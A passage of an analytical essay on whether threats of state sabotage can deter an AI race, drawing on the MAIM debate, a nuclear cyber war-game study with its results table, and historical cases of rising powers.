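A believed threat of sabotage may also fail to deter because sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers whose training run fails can go back to a saved copy. The tabletop exercises that MIRI cites also suggest that sabotage only delays, though they were few. In them, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly.

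Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it. This means *C* is about equal to *D* in the yielding rule. Since *p* and *r* − *a* cannot exceed 1, even a certain threat could not make compliance the better choice. The saboteur would have to threaten something besides the project, such as the power grid. But wider attacks are more dangerous to carry out, so the threat becomes less credible. If *D* doubles while *r* falls from 100 to 50 per cent, the threat is no stronger than before.

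The United States has already given possible saboteurs a reason to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the country's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

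Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. Minor sabotage would show a government where the line was if it did not already understand.

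The power grid is a weak example because nobody may have had a strong enough reason to attack it in peacetime. The reply on timing rests on forecasts. The defence's best point is that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, since a government that fears it must spend money on protection and may choose less alarming methods. But this is more modest than the original claim that no state would dare to race.

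Delaney gives rough probabilities for the main steps. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

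### Players with a way into nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people behave when one side can disable the other's nuclear weapons through a cyberattack. The study used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, run at sites including the Naval War College, Stanford, and universities and other institutions abroad. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

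Each team randomly received one of four briefings. Some teams had an exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned from their intelligence service that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some were in both situations, and some in neither. The exploit was very likely to work, but nobody knew how long its effects or the access would last.

Teams first faced an uprising that a neighbour had stirred up in a border region, and then a full invasion by a neighbour considering a nuclear strike. They wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from sixteen actions, and explained their reasons in surveys.

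| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used a cyber exploit against nuclear command in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable to one | 28% | Had none, though some teams added one to their plans | None |
| Neither | 28% | Had none, though some teams added one to their plans | None |

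The vulnerable teams most closely resemble a rival that believes in a dangerous capability. Of the players who were vulnerable and had no exploit of their own, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said their vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use. But few teams in the game wanted to surrender the disputed region. Some vulnerable teams planned to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour attacked its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour so. Measures like these reduce the value of the neighbour's exploit, but they make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

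Teams that had the exploit mostly used it instead of keeping it as a threat. Many thought a covert cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis than an air strike. Having the exploit also encouraged them to plan attacks by other means. Of the 43 teams that wrote about attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second crisis, 19 combined the exploit with attacks by other means, and only four planned attacks by other means alone. Fearon expects widespread hacking to make commanders less confident that any complex operation will work. But the players were more confident in their own exploit than worried about the neighbour's, although the briefings described both in nearly the same words. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

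The game has limits as evidence. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than any real one is likely to be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. Each group averaged about 29 teams, so the 21 per cent that used nuclear weapons was roughly six teams. The vulnerable teams learned of the threat from their own spies rather than from a message, so the game tested the effects of belief but not of signalling.

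Even so, it is a reason not to demonstrate access to a nuclear command system by leaving a harmless file there. Schneider's later *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) concludes that attacks that make leaders distrust their data carry the greatest risk of escalation. The file might prove the capability but also leave the rival's leaders unsure whether to believe their warning screens.

### Rises that rivals accepted

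States that feared a rival's growing power have often neither attacked it nor submitted to it. After 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States accepted that its rivals had these weapons but did not accept their demands. The Cold War disputes continued, which fits Lewis's point that a new weapon does not remove the political causes of a crisis.

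Larger changes in power have also passed without war between the old leader and the new. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power in the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union accepted its dissolution in 1991. But the political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The count depends on which rivalries he included, and it does not show that war was unavoidable in those twelve.

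The peaceful cases were unusually favourable because the country losing power could expect to survive, which is the expectation reassurance tries to create. Britain could expect to remain safe in a world led by the United States. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons after 1991, so its leaders had little reason to fear invasion. A government that expected an AI-armed rival to destroy it would have much less reason to accept losing power.

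States have been more willing to attack unfinished nuclear programmes than countries that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites before Iran had a weapon. Brodie preferred showing a fleet to showing a prototype because a fleet is more impressive, and these attacks suggest that it may also be safer. A rival that sees a prototype learns what is coming while there is still time to stop it, which is no longer possible once the force is finished. An AI laboratory that announces rapid progress towards a decisive capability likewise warns rivals while they may still be able to stop it.
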